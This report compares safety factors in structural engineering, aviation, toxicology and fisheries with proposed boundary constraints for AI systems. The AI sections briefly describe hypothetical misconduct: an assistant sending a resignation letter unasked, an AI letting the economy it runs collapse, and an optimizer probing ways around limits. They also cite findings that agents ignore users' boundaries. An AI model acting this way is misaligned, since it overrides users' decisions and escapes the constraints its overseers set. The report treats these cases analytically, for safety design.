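# Precautionary buffers in engineering and resource regulation as precedents for AI boundary constraints

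## What a precautionary buffer is, and what an AI boundary constraint is

A precautionary buffer is a zone that people keep clear between normal operation and a point beyond which they expect serious harm. They keep it because they do not know exactly where that point lies or how close they are to it. Engineers build bridges to carry more than their traffic, fisheries managers cut catches before a stock is in danger, controllers hold aircraft a minimum distance apart, and safety authorities keep houses away from explosives stores. Since 2022 some AI researchers have proposed rules for AI systems that look broadly similar. An AI boundary constraint forbids a system from crossing a protected line, such as the border of another agent's body, mind, property or decisions. Whether the older practices are a useful guide to the newer rules depends on details that we can only compare using consistent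 terms.

### The parts of a buffer

Suppose a road bridge would collapse under a load of about 100 tonnes, and the highway authority puts up a sign barring loads above 60. The *limit* is the load at which the bridge collapses. It exists whether or not anyone can locate it, and 100 tonnes is only an estimate. The *buffer* is the range from 60 tonnes up to the limit, about 40 tonnes wide. Its *outer edge* is 60 tonnes, where the rule starts to apply. A haulier using heavier and heavier lorries would reach this edge before the limit. The *response rule* specifies what must happen once somebody passes the outer edge. Here the driver turns back or, if the lorry is already on the deck, the authority closes the bridge and sends an inspector.

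The arrangement also depends on knowing one's own position. A driver who underestimates the cargo's weight by 15 tonnes, or who does not see a second lorry coming the other way, can be deep in the buffer while believing that the load is still well below the posted limit.

*Calibration* is the procedure for setting a buffer's width, here whatever reasoning led the authority to choose 60 rather than 50 or 80. *Slack* is safety beyond what the rule requires. It is usually unplanned, as when a mill supplies steel stronger than the drawings specified.

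A buffer can be expressed as a ratio or a difference. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, calls the ratio a safety factor and the difference a safety margin; the minimum distance between aircraft is a margin. The bridge has a factor of 100/60, or about 1.67, and a margin of 40 tonnes. Both give the same limit for this bridge, but for one twice as strong, the same factor gives a posted limit of 120 tonnes and the same margin gives 160.

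Most drivers already live with a buffer. Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, discuss the rule of thumb that a car on the highway should stay at least three seconds behind the one in front. At 108 kilometres an hour that comes to 90 metres. The driver estimates the position by counting, and the response rule is to slow down. Why not work out the best gap instead? Classical decision theory would have the driver pick the action A with the highest expected value,

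$$EV(A) = \sum_i \Pr\nolimits_A(o_i)\, V(o_i),$$

where each $o_i$ is a possible outcome, $\Pr_A(o_i)$ is its probability if the driver does A, and $V(o_i)$ is its value. The sum needs a probability for every outcome, a common scale for arriving late and being killed, and attention that ought to be on the road. The three-second rule needs one number. Clausen and Cantwell do not pretend that anyone derived the three; practice produced it, and it gives enough safety. They are less relaxed about the same attitude in engineering and toxicology, where the impression that a safety factor works may rest on very little information.

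### Variability, ignorance and vagueness

Three different troubles can make a buffer necessary, and a single buffer often has to deal with all of them.

*Variability* is chance variation that a probability distribution can describe. Steel beams of the same grade differ in strength. An engineer with enough test results can find the strength that 95 per cent of beams exceed and design from that figure.

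*Ignorance* is uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge or a wrong model, and it cannot be estimated from past data. The formula for how the bridge deck fails may be wrong, or the deck may fail in an unforeseen way. Hansson remarks that it is hard to see how a calculation could account for the possibility that it is itself wrong. He imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The risk analysis estimates that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved, money that would save far more people elsewhere. Hansson would keep the lifeboats because the analysis may be wrong.

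This argument sets no limit on how much reserve to add, because the analysis might always be wrong and another lifeboat might always help. Hansson himself gives the counterargument in the encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors*. A tree with a thick trunk survives storms but then loses the competition for light to taller, thinner neighbours. Unused reserve has disadvantages, and someone has to balance them against the added safety.

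Variability is also hard to separate cleanly from ignorance. Test data on a material often fit two different distributions equally well in the middle of the range. In the far tails, where the weakest beam meets the heaviest load, the two distributions can give very different probabilities, and data are scarce.

*Vagueness* is the absence of a sharp line even when all the facts are known. For example, a commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a written dialogue from 2024, asked how much of a toxin one person may feed another before it violates the other's body. The toxin could be the carbon dioxide in a breath, a little ethanol, or a lot of it. Even if we knew the exact dose and every effect it would have, we would find no particular milligram at which a drink becomes an assault. More measurement gives a better estimate of variability and research can reduce ignorance, but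 neither removes vagueness, so somebody has to choose a line.

Toxicology shows how a calibration can mix these ingredients. To get from an animal experiment to a dose that is unlikely to harm people, called the reference dose or RfD, toxicologists use a formula that Clausen and Cantwell set out as

$$RfD = \frac{NOAEL}{U_A \times U_H \times U_S \times U_D \times M}.$$

NOAEL stands for "no observed adverse effect level", a dose at which the animals showed no harm. $U_A$ allows for the step from animals to humans and $U_H$ for unusually sensitive people; both are commonly 10. $U_S$ covers studies that were too short, $U_D$ covers gaps in the data, and experts set $M$ by judgement. Suppose rats showed no harm at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day in a 90-day study. Dividing by 10, 10, 5, 1 and 1 gives a reference dose of 50/500, or 0.1 milligrams per kilogram a day. $U_H$ mainly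 accounts for variability among people, while $U_S$ and $U_D$ account for ignorance and would shrink with better studies.

Engineers used safety factors for about a century before toxicologists did. The German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a safety factor of 2 for tension in the 1860s. In 1954 Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed dividing the dose found harmless in animals by 100. Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson (2006), in *Generalizing the safety factor approach*, compared the two traditions and found "no signs of previous communication" between them. Yet both disciplines had encountered the difference between variability and ignorance and the importance of distribution tails. Both also faced countervailing risks, which are dangers created by the precaution itself. For example, a weight limit on a bridge may send heavy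 lorries past a school. Clausen and colleagues concluded that future work should draw on every field that uses such factors.

Two disciplines arrived at the same device separately, which suggests that it answers a common problem and is more than a local habit. This is much weaker evidence that 2 or 100 is a good number. Toxicologists, for example, cannot test their number by giving people harmful doses.

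### The agent-boundaries proposal

The idea of an AI boundary constraint began as a criticism of game theory. In *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022), AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that formal accounts of rational agents mostly leave out the boundary that separates every living system from its surroundings. Critch's examples were a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall and a national border. Critch treated boundaries as more than social norms. Bargaining theory, for instance, assumes that each party has a fallback if talks fail, such as a home to return to, and a fallback is only worth something if the other side cannot wreck it. Critch also argued that whether AI causes human extinction depends largely on whether the boundaries around human bodies, minds and territories hold.

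In a sequel, *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch formalized the idea using Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so that once the state of the blanket is known, learning about the outside doesn't help predict the inside. A person's senses come close to being part of one, since events in a room normally reach the person's thoughts only through the eyes, ears and skin.

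Critch divides the blanket into a passive part, through which the world acts on the system, and an active part, through which the system acts on the world. No real blanket is perfect, so the definition allows for leakage, and measuring that leakage is a separate problem.

Crossing a boundary does not always violate it. Critch imagines two single-celled organisms that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Each opens through its own decision process, so neither violates the other. In the 2024 dialogue, David Dalrymple (davidad) pointed out that an overzealous guardian of boundaries would stop a surgeon from operating on a patient who had agreed to the operation. Any workable constraint therefore needs some account of consent.

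davidad turned the concept into a safety plan. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), davidad hoped that people could write down a set of features of possible futures, each measuring some kind of violation, such that keeping them all near zero would make human survival very likely. Boundaries were the leading candidate for these features. *boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality*, a summary that davidad endorsed, places the target somewhere between everything people would want on full reflection and the bare instruction not to kill everyone. An AI system held to this target would not need to understand all of human ethics, but it also would not cure cancer, which happens inside the boundary.

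Critics doubt that respecting boundaries is enough to make an AI safe. A commenter on the *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* described an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining it. Everyone dies, even though the AI never violated anyone's boundaries. The compiler replied that if the AI had promised its support, withdrawing it would be a kind of theft. This reply only covers cases where the AI made a promise. In other cases the objection seems to stand, and it counts against treating boundary constraints as the whole of safety, though not against having them.

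Davidad directed a £59 million British government programme that grew out of the plan, and has since moved to an advisory role. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and on tools for mathematically verifying software. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview, davidad gave up the assumption that the world would coordinate to make everyone use AI safely. This change of mind concerns politics and how benign AI systems are likely to be, and leaves open whether anyone can specify and enforce a boundary constraint.

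### An assistant that may advise but not decide

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant whether to give up a secure job to look after a sick parent. The constraint allows the assistant to advise but not to take over the decision. It cannot forbid all influence, because that would forbid all advice. A speech published by the University of Oxford (2026) uses good philosophical conversation as its model. In such a conversation, one person's questions may change another's view, but the view is still the other person's own.

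An assistant can lay out the drawbacks of each option and say which it would favour and why, but it is plainly past the limit if it sends a resignation letter from the user's account without asking. The hard cases lie between these two, and they occur in practice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, reports assistants writing complete scripts for value-laden personal decisions, which users then appeared to follow word for word. But a user who made the choice weeks ago and only wanted help with the wording loses nothing by getting such a script.

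A designer might set the outer edge well short of the limit by requiring that, on matters like this, the user state a choice and a reason before the assistant drafts a final letter. Under the response rule, the assistant would stop drafting and return the question to the user. All three problems apply here. First, users vary in how readily they defer to a machine, and a survey could describe that variation. Second, the assistant does not know whether this user has talked to anyone else, and the designer's theory of how advice affects people may be wrong. Third, there is no sharp line between persuading someone and deciding for them.

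The buffer has a countervailing risk, since a user who has already decided gets a tiresome question at a bad moment. But the designer can't simply rely on the assistant to notice when it is near a boundary. *BARC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on harmless-looking requests with risky consequences, found that they often comply and ignore unstated social boundaries.

A constraint of this kind governs an AI's conduct. It differs from a *capability threshold*, which is a level of AI ability at which a developer's or regulator's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Several companies have policies that set such thresholds. A threshold limits what a developer may build or release, and the developer tests the model to estimate where it stands relative to the threshold, ideally before the public uses it. A model can overstep without reaching any threshold, as when a weak chatbot runs a lonely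 person's life, and a model far above a threshold may never overstep with anyone.

Engineers can calibrate the bridge's buffer in tonnes, using test results and a long record of bridges that stood or fell, but the assistant's designer has no agreed unit for how much of a decision a user has handed over. The assistant's buffer may also have to withstand an *optimizer*, a system that searches many options for the one that scores best on a given measure. Hauliers may overload a lorry now and then, but an optimizer can try thousands of ways around a limit. These differences raise the questions of how to size the buffer of an AI boundary constraint and whether it would hold against the system it is supposed to bind.

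## Structural safety factors

Structural engineers have used explicit safety factors for about 170 years. For the first century they could not calculate how safe a given factor made a structure, and once they had the mathematics, they used it mainly to reproduce the safety that the old factors already gave. Structural engineering is therefore a well-documented case of sizing a buffer, but much of the sizing rests on experience that a new field does not have.

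### From rules of thumb to written factors

Builders before the eighteenth century rarely calculated strength. The stone in a Greek temple or a Roman arch carried a stress one or two orders of magnitude below its crushing strength (Teichgräber, 2024, *On the edge of structural code development*). Whether a building stood depended on its shape, so the written rules were geometrical. Vitruvius, for example, told temple builders to space columns two and a quarter diameters apart. When the shape was new, as with Gothic churches, builders often needed several attempts before one stayed up.

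Iron let designers make structural members thin enough that their strength became a concern. In 1847 a cast-iron railway bridge at Chester collapsed under a train, killing five people, and the British government set up a royal commission on iron in railway structures. According to American Scientist, the commission tested full-size cast-iron girders and confirmed that repeated loading weakened them. It also asked leading bridge designers how large a safety factor to use. According to a lecture quoted in *1849-1850 Royal Commission bridge safety factor study*, one designer answered three, another answered seven, and the commission settled on six. The lecture doesn't show how the commission derived six, and there may never have been a derivation. Hansson traces the earliest recorded use of the term "safety factor" to an 1858 textbook by the Scottish engineer W. J. M. Rankine.

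Engineers then began to vary the factor with the material and the kind of load. Chest of Books' *Safe Or Working Stresses For Cast Iron Wrought Iron And Steel* reproduces a table from an old building manual. Its factors are 3 for a wrought-iron girder under a still load, 6 for one under a moving load, 4 for a steel bridge, and 10 for a cast-iron pillar exposed to sideways shocks. A passage under YourDictionary's *factor of safety* attributes the doubling for moving loads to an 1869 book by the engineer Unwin.

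Safety factors fell over time. According to Teichgräber, the British factor for reinforcing steel was 2.0 in the early twentieth century. In 1939, when steel was scarce, the British Standards Institution cut it to 1.6 for bending and 1.8 for direct tension. After the war, engineers thought the lower factors had been reasonable and settled on 1.7 for both. The wartime cut was in effect an experiment with a smaller buffer, though it was probably too short for many of the buildings to have been exposed to a rare storm or snowfall.

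Old and new safety factors are hard to compare because engineers changed the limit to which they applied them. The manual applied its factor of 4 to the stress at which the metal breaks, while later steel specifications applied theirs to the yield stress, at which steel starts to deform permanently. For a steel that breaks at 1.5 times its yield stress, a factor of 4 against breaking is only about 2.7 against yielding. American rules of the late 1970s let designers load some steel beams to 0.66 of the yield stress, a factor of about 1.5, so the buffer shrank by less than a drop from 4 to 1.5 suggests.

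### The aircraft factor of 1.5

Aviation adopted a single safety factor, 1.5, and has kept it. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen of NASA trace its history in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*. Aircraft engineers call the highest load they expect in service the "limit load". Despite its name, this is where the buffer begins. The structure must withstand 1.5 times this load, the "ultimate load", without failing. If an aircraft has exceeded its limit load and may have bent, its operator must inspect and repair it before it flies again.

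In the early 1920s the nominal safety factor for aircraft structures was 2.0. The US Army Air Corps wrote 1.5 into its requirements in 1930, at first only for loads on the tail, and made it a formal design requirement in March 1934. The number came from engineers noticing that aircraft with an inferred factor of 1.5 were flying safely, not from a derivation. Zipay and colleagues compare it to the rules of baseball, which also have no single origin. US regulations still require a factor of 1.5 for transport aircraft.

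Zipay and colleagues reject the popular story that the factor came from aluminium, which supposedly breaks at 1.5 times its yield stress, because the Air Corps had adopted 1.5 for tails before it began using the relevant alloy. The ratio of breaking stress to yield stress also varied widely among the materials of the time, from 1.25 for spruce in compression to 1.85 for one kind of aluminium sheet.

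Hansson reports that standard accounts of structural mechanics list five things that safety factors guard against: heavier loads than expected, weaker material than expected, imperfect theory, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Zipay and colleagues give the extra 50 per cent in the aircraft factor a much narrower purpose. They reserve it for loads above the expected maximum, for the bending that such loads cause, and for parts that are slightly thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. Separate rules deal with variation in material strength, and engineers are supposed to catch bad analysis and misdrilled holes before the aircraft flies. If the factor happens to save an aircraft with a missing fastener, Zipay and colleagues call that serendipity; this report calls it slack. The extra metal resists any load, but an engineer who relies on it to excuse a careless calculation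 leaves less of it to withstand the heavy loads of a storm.

Aircraft sometimes need their structural safety margin. In 1963 a Boeing 720 broke up in a thunderstorm over the Everglades. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, with forces of up to five times gravity, and the crew recovered control. The margin adds modest weight. Zipay and colleagues estimate that designing to a safety factor of 1.4 instead of 1.5 saves about 4 per cent of an aircraft's structural weight, and designing to 1.25 saves about 10.5 per cent.

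The history of two spacecraft safety factors is a warning to anyone who borrows a margin, because in both cases people copied the number without a condition that had helped to justify it. Spacecraft use a factor of 1.4, which came from a study for the booster of the X-20, a US Air Force spaceplane. Engineers there paired it with a second factor of 1.1 against yielding. NASA programmes later accepted 1.4 without the 1.1, and added other safeguards, such as updating the ascent software on launch day to keep loads down. The second case dates from early in the Space Shuttle programme, when engineers agreed that modifications to certain Air Force payloads could skip testing if calculations showed a factor of 2.0. Those payloads had already passed tests to their ultimate load. Payload designers came to treat a factor of 2.0 as a general reason for not testing structures, which Zipay and colleagues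 call unacceptable practice.

### Strength, load and the reliability index

A safety factor of 1.5 means that the strength is 1.5 times the load, but it does not measure how much either one varies. To account for this variation, engineers treat the strength $R$ and the load $Q$ as random variables. The structure fails when $R - Q$ is negative.

Suppose that $R$ and $Q$ are independent and that each follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Their difference is then normal too. Its mean is the difference of the two means, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. The *reliability index* $\beta$ counts how many standard deviations separate the average outcome from failure:

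$$\beta = \frac{\mu_R - \mu_Q}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_Q^2}}, \qquad P_f = \Phi(-\beta).$$

Here $\mu$ is a mean, $\sigma$ is a standard deviation, and $P_f$ is the probability of failure. The term $\Phi(-\beta)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies more than $\beta$ standard deviations below its mean.

Take a structure with a mean strength of 150 and a mean load of 100, so that its safety factor is 1.5. If the standard deviations are 15 for strength and 10 for load, then

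$$\beta = \frac{150-100}{\sqrt{15^2+10^2}} = \frac{50}{18.03} \approx 2.77,$$

and the failure probability is about 0.003, or 1 in 360. Now halve both standard deviations, perhaps because the mill controls its steel better and someone polices the loading. The factor is still 1.5, but $\beta$ doubles to 5.55 and the failure probability falls to about 1 in 70 million. The designer could use this improvement to save material instead. A mean strength of 125 would bring $\beta$ back to 2.77, so with the smaller deviations a factor of 1.25 gives the same risk as 1.5 gave before.

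The result depends on the assumed shape of the distributions. Engineers often prefer the lognormal distribution, which cannot go below zero. For lognormal strength and load a good approximation is

$$\beta = \frac{\ln(\mu_R/\mu_Q)}{\sqrt{V_R^2+V_Q^2}},$$

where $V$ is the standard deviation divided by the mean. In the first version of the example both $V$s are 0.10, $\beta$ is 2.87 and the failure probability is 1 in 480, not far from the earlier 1 in 360. In the second version $\beta$ is 5.73 and the probability is about 1 in 200 million, a third of the earlier figure. As with tests of materials, the choice of distribution matters most in the tails.

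The reliability index $\beta$ can depend on how an engineer writes the failure condition. Ellingwood, Galambos and colleagues (1980), in a report for the US National Bureau of Standards, calculated it for a steel beam in bending. A simple method that approximates the failure condition around the average values gave 3.97 when they compared bending moments and 4.28 when they compared stresses. They instead made the approximation at the point on the boundary between safe and failed that lies nearest to the averages, measured in standard deviations. This method gives the same $\beta$ however the engineer writes the condition, and it gave 5.14 for this beam.

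### Calibrating a building code

A code committee does the probability analysis once and turns it into factors that designers can apply with ordinary arithmetic, because few designers want to repeat the analysis for every beam. Allen, Nowak and Bathurst (2005), in *Calibration to Determine Load and Resistance Factors for Geotechnical and Structural Design*, set out the steps of this calibration, partly because many members of the American bridge committee felt that engineers did not understand the process well.

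The usual format replaces the single safety factor with several partial ones:

$$\phi R_n \ge \sum_i \gamma_i Q_i.$$

$R_n$ is the strength that the design formula predicts, and the resistance factor $\phi$, normally below 1, reduces it. Each $Q_i$ is a load, such as the building's own weight or the wind, and its load factor $\gamma_i$ usually increases it. Because each load has its own factor, an unpredictable load can have a larger factor than a predictable one.

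Ellingwood and colleagues calibrated load factors of this kind for American buildings. They first chose representative members, including beams, columns and walls in steel, concrete, aluminium, masonry and timber, and collected statistics on strengths and loads. A building's own weight, or *dead load*, varies little, with a $V$ of about 0.10. The weight of people and furniture, or *live load*, has a $V$ of 0.25, and the load from the strongest wind in 50 years has a $V$ of 0.37.

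They then calculated the $\beta$ that the codes in force in 1979 gave such members. Nobody had designed those codes to produce a particular $\beta$, and the results varied widely.

| Member and load | $\beta$ implied by the codes of 1979 |
|---|---|
| Steel beam, dead and live load | 2.5 |
| Concrete beam, dead and live load | 2.8 |
| Brick wall, inspected workmanship, dead and live load | 7.4 |
| The same brick wall, uninspected | 4.7 |
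| Steel beam, with earthquake, Boston | 2.0 |
| Steel beam, with earthquake, Los Angeles | 1.5 |

Ellingwood and colleagues then chose a target $\beta$ of 3.0 for dead load with live load or snow, 2.5 when wind was involved and 1.75 for earthquakes. They took these values from existing designs because the profession generally agreed that those designs were satisfactory. If $\beta$ is read as a probability of failure over 50 years, 3.0 means about 1 in 740 and 1.75 about 1 in 25. They suspected that part of this difference was only apparent, since wall panels and neighbouring members help to carry the load in a real building. They kept the lower values for the time being, but challenged the profession to justify or raise them.

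The last step was to solve for the factors. For any mix of loads $j$, the probability method gives the strength $R_j^{*}$ that meets the target exactly. The design formula, with the same load factors for every mix, gives a slightly different strength $R_j$. The team looked for the factors that made the total mismatch as small as possible:

$$\min_{\phi,\,\gamma}\ \sum_j p_j\,(R_j^{*} - R_j)^2,$$

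where $p_j$ is the weight given to each mix according to how common it is. These weights were the team's best estimates, without much data behind them. Squaring the mismatch penalizes a structure that is too strong as much as one that is equally too weak, which is an odd choice if collapse is the main worry. Ellingwood and colleagues knew that they could penalize weakness more heavily, but preferred a simple rule for a first attempt.

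Professional habit also influenced the result. The best factor for dead load was about 1.10. The team set it at 1.2 because they doubted that engineers would accept anything so low. With 1.6 for live load, the basic rule became

$$\phi R_n \ge 1.2D + 1.6L,$$

where $D$ is the dead load and $L$ the live load. The best $\phi$ for steel beams was then 0.78.

The new rule for steel requires a wider buffer when more of the load is live, and so less predictable. Suppose one beam carries a dead load of 100 and a live load of 50, and another carries a dead load of 50 and a live load of 100. An older rule multiplied the total load by 1.7, so both beams needed a strength of 255. The new rule multiplies the dead load by 1.2 and the live load by 1.6, then divides the sum by 0.78. The first beam now needs a strength of $(120+80)/0.78$, or about 256, and the second needs $(60+160)/0.78$, or about 282.

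American bridge engineers chose their target in much the same way. As Dennis Mertz explained in ASPIRE's *AASHTO LRFD* (2008), the committee that wrote the 1994 bridge specifications analysed a sample of bridges designed under the earlier rules. The average chance that a member would fail was about 2 in 10,000, a $\beta$ of 3.5, and the committee made this average the target. Some short bridges had a $\beta$ of 1.5, or a failure chance of about 6 in 100, yet nobody considered them unsafe. Mertz concluded that the new rules had made bridges more uniformly safe, but that the level of safety remained "relatively subjective".

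This way of choosing a target is weak because engineers accept the old designs on the grounds that few have collapsed, and the rarity of collapses reveals little about the exact level of safety. If each of a thousand bridges had a 2 in 10,000 chance of collapse, there would still be an 82 per cent chance that all of them stood. They would also probably all stand if the true chance were one in many millions, so a clean record does little to distinguish the two cases. Experience can therefore show that a buffer is wide enough, but can hardly show that it is wider than necessary. This kind of calibration also requires an existing stock of accepted designs.

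### The second-generation Eurocodes

European engineers are addressing the same questions as they revise the Eurocodes, the common standards for structural design. Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, tested a draft of the new edition, which was due for publication by 2026. The draft offers three formulas for combining loads, and each country chooses one. Köhler and colleagues calculated $\beta$ for 810 design cases and weighted each case by how common it is.

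The target reliability index ($\beta$) is 3.8 over 50 years. The simplest formula averaged 3.74, and the other two averaged 3.51 and 3.48. Under the simplest formula, individual cases ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, or from about 8 failures in 1,000 to about 3 in a million. Two structures that correctly follow the same rule can therefore differ in calculated risk by a factor of more than 2,000.

Much of the spread comes from using one load factor, 1.5, for wind, snow and floor loads, although these are not equally uncertain. Köhler and colleagues let the factors differ and chose the values that minimized the squared distance from the target. The factor rose to 1.94 for wind, 2.35 for snow and 1.60 for floor loads, while the factor for permanent loads fell from 1.35 to 1.19. The standard deviation of $\beta$ across the cases fell from 0.46 to 0.24, but designers would have to use three factors for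 wind, snow and floor loads instead of one. Köhler and colleagues call the new factors preliminary, but they think the present unevenness wastes a great deal of building material.

The averages are uncertain because they depend on many assumptions about loads and strengths. Countries have used one or another of the three formulas for about 20 years, and nobody has reported more failures as a result. This is reassuring about all three, although failures are so rare that a difference between the formulas might not have shown up.

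### Notional probabilities and hidden safety

Ellingwood and colleagues call a failure probability such as 2 in 10,000 "notional", useful at best for comparing one design with another. Reliability engineers do not expect that share of bridge members to fail. One reason is that the statistics are incomplete. The spread assigned to each load or strength combines measured variation with an allowance for errors in the models, which engineers often have to set by judgement, so $\beta$ depends on both. The calculation also usually covers one member at a time. In many bridges, a girder that begins to give way passes some of its load to its neighbours, so the bridge is less likely to fail than its weakest girder.

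Human error works in the opposite direction, and the calculations mostly leave it out. They account for some ordinary differences in workmanship, which is why the uninspected brick wall scores so much lower than the inspected one. But the formula for $\beta$ has no term for an engineer who forgets a load or a contractor who leaves out half the reinforcement.

As engineers control ordinary variation better, a larger share of the remaining risk comes from things they left out of the calculation. The structure with the smaller standard deviations has a calculated failure probability of 1 in 70 million. If there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that a mistake halves its strength, from 150 to 75, it would almost certainly fail in that case under a load of about 100. Its real probability of failure is then about 1 in 10,000, nearly 7,000 times the calculated one. For the structure with the larger deviations,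 the same chance of a mistake only raises the probability from about 28 to 29 in 10,000.

A code can also contain what Teichgräber calls *hidden safety*, which does not appear in its safety factors. It arises when the code's standard models are conservative, for example because they overestimate loads or underestimate strength. The Eurocode factor for the strength of steel is 1.0, which adds no buffer. But in the data that Köhler and colleagues used, the nominal strength of steel is 0.83 of its average strength, and steel beams on average carry 1.15 times the bending that the formula predicts. Dividing 1.15 by 0.83 gives an average reserve of about 39 per cent before any load factor.

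Hidden safety does no harm while everyone uses the standard models, but it can be lost when an engineer substitutes a better one. Suppose the code's wind formula gives a load of 120 for a building where the real load is 100. With a safety factor of 1.5, the engineer designs for 180, which is 1.8 times the real load. If a wind-tunnel study then gives the correct load of 100, the engineer designs for 150. The factor is the same and the design still follows the rules, but the building is a sixth weaker. The better model also reduces uncertainty, which makes the building safer for a given strength. Teichgräber shows how to weigh these two effects and adjust the partial factors when a more advanced model replaces the standard one.

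### Should probabilities replace safety factors?

The abstract of *A history of the safety factors* (*The Structural Engineer*, 2011) notes that it looks strange to outsiders when engineers calculate stresses to within 0.01 per cent and then add a margin of 50 to 100 per cent. Some theorists have wanted to abandon the safety factor altogether. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design*, a paper in the American Society of Civil Engineers library, argues that because strength and load both vary, their ratio also varies, so no single value of it has much engineering significance. It argues that the probability of failure is the only rational measure of safety and should replace the factor.

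The worked example supports half of this argument. A factor of 1.5 corresponded to a risk of 1 in 360 in one case and 1 in 70 million in the other, so the factor alone is a poor measure of safety. It can still be a useful rule, however. Clausen and Cantwell regard safety factor rules as methods for reaching a decision when data are incomplete, not as definitions of what makes the decision right.

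Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that engineers need both probabilistic design and safety factors. They find probabilistic analysis particularly useful for setting priorities and for judging how effective a safety measure is. In most applications, however, the uncertainty is too great for it to produce an objective probability of failure. Safety factors remain indispensable against dangers whose probability nobody can meaningfully estimate.

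The case for keeping safety factors is strong, but a factor protects against unforeseen errors only up to its own size. With a factor of 1.5 and an average load, a structure can lose a third of its strength to an unforeseen error and still stand, but it would fail if it lost half. No calculation shows that the loss will stay within a third, so Zipay and colleagues insist that a high factor cannot make up for a bad design. Inspection and testing have to catch the larger mistakes.

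In practice, building codes are close to what Doorn and Hansson recommend. Committees use probabilities to choose the safety factors that designers then apply. Larsen and Raju, in *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*, want aerospace engineers to do the same, though that would require intensive calibration studies of loads and strengths.

The derivation of $\beta$ assumes that load and strength are independent. This assumption is safer for buildings than for most other things people want to protect, because a thicker beam does not make the wind blow harder. People, however, do adjust to added safety. Hansson cites evidence that drivers whose cars had better brakes drove faster or braked later. If the users of the structure in the first example noticed how strong it was and raised the average load from 100 to 120, $\beta$ would fall from 2.77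 to 1.66, and the probability of failure would rise from about 0.003 to nearly 0.05. This increase could not be predicted from load records made before the change. An AI system that searches for the most it can do within a constraint would behave more like these users than like the wind, because its actions would depend on the safety margin.

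## Limit and precautionary reference points in fisheries

Fisheries managers know less about their limits than bridge engineers do. An engineer can load a girder until it breaks, and can weigh a lorry. Managers cannot be certain where a fish stock stops replacing itself until they have fished it past that point, and they cannot count the fish. Stock assessments estimate the size of the stock from catches, surveys and a mathematical model, and the next assessment often changes the figure by a third or more. A fisheries buffer therefore has to cover errors in both the limit and the estimated size of the stock.

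### Two lines for one stock

The 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement gave fisheries managers two kinds of reference point. According to the summary in *Workshop on ICES reference points (WKREF1)* (Albertsen, Bartolino and colleagues, 2022), a limit reference point keeps fishing within safe biological bounds, while a target reference point is a level that managers should not exceed on average. Managers can therefore exceed a target in some years if they stay far enough below it in others, but crossing a limit may do lasting harm.

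The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) advises governments on fish stocks in the Northeast Atlantic. It measures a stock by its spawning biomass, the total weight of the mature fish. Its limit, $B_{\text{lim}}$, is the spawning biomass below which reproduction is impaired, so that fewer young fish join the stock each year. ICES sets a precautionary level, $B_{\text{pa}}$, above this limit to allow for error in its estimate of the stock. If a stock appears to be at $B_{\text{pa}}$, it is very probably still above $B_{\text{lim}}$. The range between the two levels is a buffer, which a shrinking stock enters when it falls below $B_{\text{pa}}$.

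### How scientists locate the limit

To estimate $B_{\text{lim}}$, scientists plot the spawning biomass of each year against the number of young fish, or recruits, that it produced. They often fit two straight lines to the points, a method called segmented regression:

$$R(S) = \begin{cases} aS & \text{if } S < B_{\text{lim}} \\ aB_{\text{lim}} & \text{if } S \ge B_{\text{lim}} \end{cases}$$

$S$ is the spawning biomass, $R$ is the number of recruits, and $a$ is the number of recruits per tonne of spawners when the stock is small. Above the breakpoint, extra spawners add no recruits, perhaps because the young compete for food. Below it, halving the spawners halves the recruits. Fitting the model means finding the slope $a$ and the breakpoint that best match the data.

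This method needs data from years when the stock was above the breakpoint and years when it was below. If managers have always kept a stock large, they have no record of what happens when it is small, just as engineers learn little about the load that would collapse a bridge by studying only bridges that are still standing. Other stocks have varied widely in size with no visible pattern in recruitment. ICES guidelines sort stock-recruitment plots into six types and recommend a different treatment for each. When no breakpoint is visible, scientists commonly use the lowest spawning biomass on record as $B_{\text{lim}}$.

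A 1998 ICES definition placed the limit where recruitment becomes impaired "or the dynamics of the stock are unknown". A limit of the second kind marks the lowest stock size observed, and the true danger point may be far below it. Awkwardly, a stock that fishers have driven very low therefore gets a lower limit than a similar stock they have fished lightly.

*The ICES MSY approach to reference point estimation is not precautionary* (Winker, Cardinale and colleagues, 2025) lists the limits for four stocks that ICES assessed in 2025. Scientists set these limits on four different bases.

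| Stock | Basis for $B_{\text{lim}}$ | $B_{\text{lim}}$ (tonnes) | $B_{\text{pa}}$ (tonnes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White anglerfish | 10% of the unfished stock | 2,936 | 4,373 | 1.49 |
| Black-bellied anglerfish | Lowest spawning biomass that gave median recruitment | 788 | 1,095 | 1.39 |
| Pollack | Spawning biomass in 2020 | 14,298 | 19,869 | 1.39 |
| Blackspot seabream | 15% of the unfished stock | 412 | 690 | 1.67 |

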